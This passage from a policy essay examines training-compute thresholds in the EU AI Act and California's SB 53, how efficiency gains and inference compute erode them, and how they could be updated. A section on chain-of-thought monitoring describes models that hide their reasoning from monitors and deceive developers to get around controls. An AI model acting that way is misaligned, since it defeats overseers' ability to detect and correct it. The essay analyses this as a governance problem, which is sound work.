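| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
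| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If the computation needed to match the original model falls to a third each year, a developer could do it after three years with about a 27th of the original amount. If it falls to a sixth each year, the developer would need less than 10^23 floating-point operations after three years. The German trade magazine article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the EU does not count models below that threshold as general-purpose.

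The rates are very uncertain. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but their range ran from five to 14 months, equivalent to efficiency improving between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. Their data ended in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Erben and colleagues say that measuring efficiency at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Progress may therefore not follow a smooth yearly rate.

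The largest training runs have been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models. Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would exceed 10^25 operations by various dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

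More efficient training is a reason to lower the compute threshold, and larger training runs are a reason to raise it. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. It should rise if it is meant to identify the newest and most capable models, but fall if it is meant to identify every model that could help someone build a weapon. Officially, both laws have the first purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold should single out the most advanced models, and California's definition is also meant to follow the frontier.

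People worry about the most advanced models because of what those models can do, and a model that can help with a weapon can still do so after a better one appears. Society may adapt, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the older model could exploit. Where it doesn't, a threshold that rises with the frontier will gradually exempt models as dangerous as those it was written for. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

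### Computation after training

Both thresholds leave out the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A developer can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best result. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are even roughly right, the training computation needed for a capability could fall a hundredfold without any improvement in training.

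*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of the computation used in training and the computation used per answer, each with its own weight. If both weights are 1, a model trained with 10^25 operations that spends 10^14 on an answer scores 25 + 14 = 39, the same as a model trained with 10^24 that spends 10^15. This would be fairer than counting training alone, but legislators would have to choose the weights, and there is less evidence for any particular weights than for the threshold. Developers also can't know before release how much computation customers will use.

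### Thresholds as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the European study, defends thresholds as a way to decide which models to examine more closely. It argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that only the test results should determine what safeguards a model needs. A rough proxy is then acceptable, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and they do them once or twice a year.

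Computation also has practical advantages over other measures. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while capability tests require a finished model, and popular tests soon become too easy. The amount of training data is a far less reliable guide to capability than computation, according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register. The paper supports computation as an imperfect measure for now, but recommends giving developers the option of a test based on capabilities. It also argues that developers have to track computation anyway to report their energy use. Using one measurement for several duties is sensible, but it is also an early sign of an installed base, because replacing the measurement in one duty saves little work while the others still rely on it.

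The defence is convincing for large new models, but not for smaller ones that catch up later. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it notices the model first. Regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of them has an independent technical way to check reported figures. The technical basis of these thresholds has therefore weakened but not failed. They remain a reasonable first filter, but would become outdated if many of the most capable models fell below them.

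### Who can change the numbers

The EU can change its threshold more easily. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the law, requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no deadline. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under powers a law gives it, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In the July 2026 text, the threshold was still 10^25, a year after the Commission's outside experts had recommended raising it to 10^26.

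In California, only the Legislature can change the number. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definition starting in 2027. SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definition. California is better placed than OSHA, which must justify each new exposure limit separately and defend it in court, but legislators can ignore the department's advice.

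The Department's instructions also favour keeping a threshold based on computation. The Department must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Computation does well on all three criteria, even if it becomes a poor predictor of danger. The Department must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition as far as it suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted a compute threshold, the Department would therefore probably recommend the same one.

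### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text, usually with another AI model, for signs of planned misbehavior. It requires few resources and can reveal a plan before the model carries it out.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning assumes that the reasoning reflects what produces the model's behaviour. This assumption can fail if models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. It can also fail if a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and still behave in the same way. In 2026, developers reported that written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide to what their models were doing, but they generally still use it alongside other safeguards.

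No frontier AI law seems to require the practice by name. Under SB 53, an incident is reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around "controls or monitoring" in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but the developer chooses what monitoring to use. The practice can still become binding indirectly, because a developer that describes it in a published framework has to follow that framework until the developer publishes a change and a justification.

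The bigger worry is that a failure in monitoring a model's written reasoning would be hard to detect. A developer that relies on this reasoning to catch deception will catch less of it as the reasoning becomes less honest. It will then have fewer incidents to report, which its managers and the state could take as evidence that the monitoring works. To find out whether it does, the developer would need a check that doesn't rely on the reasoning, such as planting a known fault in a model and testing whether the monitor detects it.

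### Will AI requirements persist?

Outdated safety requirements are less likely to persist in AI than in the older cases, for several reasons. A handful of developers build the most advanced models, so they can agree on a change far more easily than 400 makers of fire doors. They also replace their models every few months, while a building may stand for a century, so a safeguard tied to one generation of models soon has few deployed models that depend on it. Enforcement is also weak, so a developer that finds a requirement inconvenient may stop following it.

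The supports described above make AI safety requirements harder to remove, and so does concern for reputation. Journalists report a dropped safeguard as a retreat whether or not it was useful. If an accident follows, the executive who removed the safeguard will get the blame, much as a manager who abolishes password expiry gets blamed for a later breach.

Technical safeguards inside the companies will probably keep changing quickly, and developers will probably drop some good ones along with the bad. Thresholds, published frameworks, certificates and audit checklists will probably last much longer, since changing them takes a legislature, a committee or a whole profession. Of the two compute thresholds, California's seems more likely to be out of date and still in force in 2030, because the European Commission can initially act alone to change the EU's, and both its experts and the industry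 have given it reasons to do so.

This forecast could easily be wrong, and the next few years should test it. The case for persistence would look stronger if California's Department of Technology recommended a new definition and the Legislature kept the old one for several years, or if auditors or insurers kept asking for a safeguard after its developers had shown that it no longer worked. The case would look weaker if the Commission changed its threshold by 2028, or if developers dropped chain-of-thought monitoring from their frameworks, explained why, and met no resistance from regulators. If a developer quietly stopped following its framework and faced no penalty, that would suggest that abandonment is the greater danger. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how much enforcement to expect.

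### Expiry dates, delegated updating and recorded reasons

An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider a threshold, but if they failed to agree on a new one, the most capable models would have no rules. A threshold that changed automatically would be safer. For example, a law could cut its threshold by two-thirds every year unless the regulator published a different figure with reasons. Developers and regulators would then both have a strong motive to seek a review, since inaction would bring more of the developers' models under the law and leave regulators with too many to assess.

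Erben and colleagues discuss a simpler automatic rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would keep up with the frontier without further decisions. But developers could influence it by choosing which runs to disclose, it would be hard for them to plan around, and it would not account for gains in efficiency. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that monitors the field and adjusts the threshold.

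Delegated updating of this kind is probably the most useful remedy, provided that the regulator has a deadline. The EU could set one by replacing "when necessary" with a requirement that the Commission publish a decision every year, even if it leaves the number unchanged. The main danger is that industry could pressure a regulator into weakening a rule with little public debate, so the law should require the regulator to give its evidence.

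Medical device regulation offers a model for safeguards, as opposed to thresholds. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration uses predetermined change control plans for devices that keep changing after approval. The manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance what the manufacturer may change and how it will show that the new version is safe. An AI developer could similarly state in its framework what evidence would make it drop chain-of-thought monitoring, and what it would use instead. If a safeguard failed, the developer could then drop it more easily without looking careless. It would also be harder to drop a sound safeguard for commercial reasons.

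Recording the reasons for a requirement would take little effort and would help with all of these problems. A legislature that adopts a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations could state which models it wants to cover, what evidence led it to that number, and what would show that the number no longer works. Later reviewers could check the threshold against that record, though the record would not force anyone to act.
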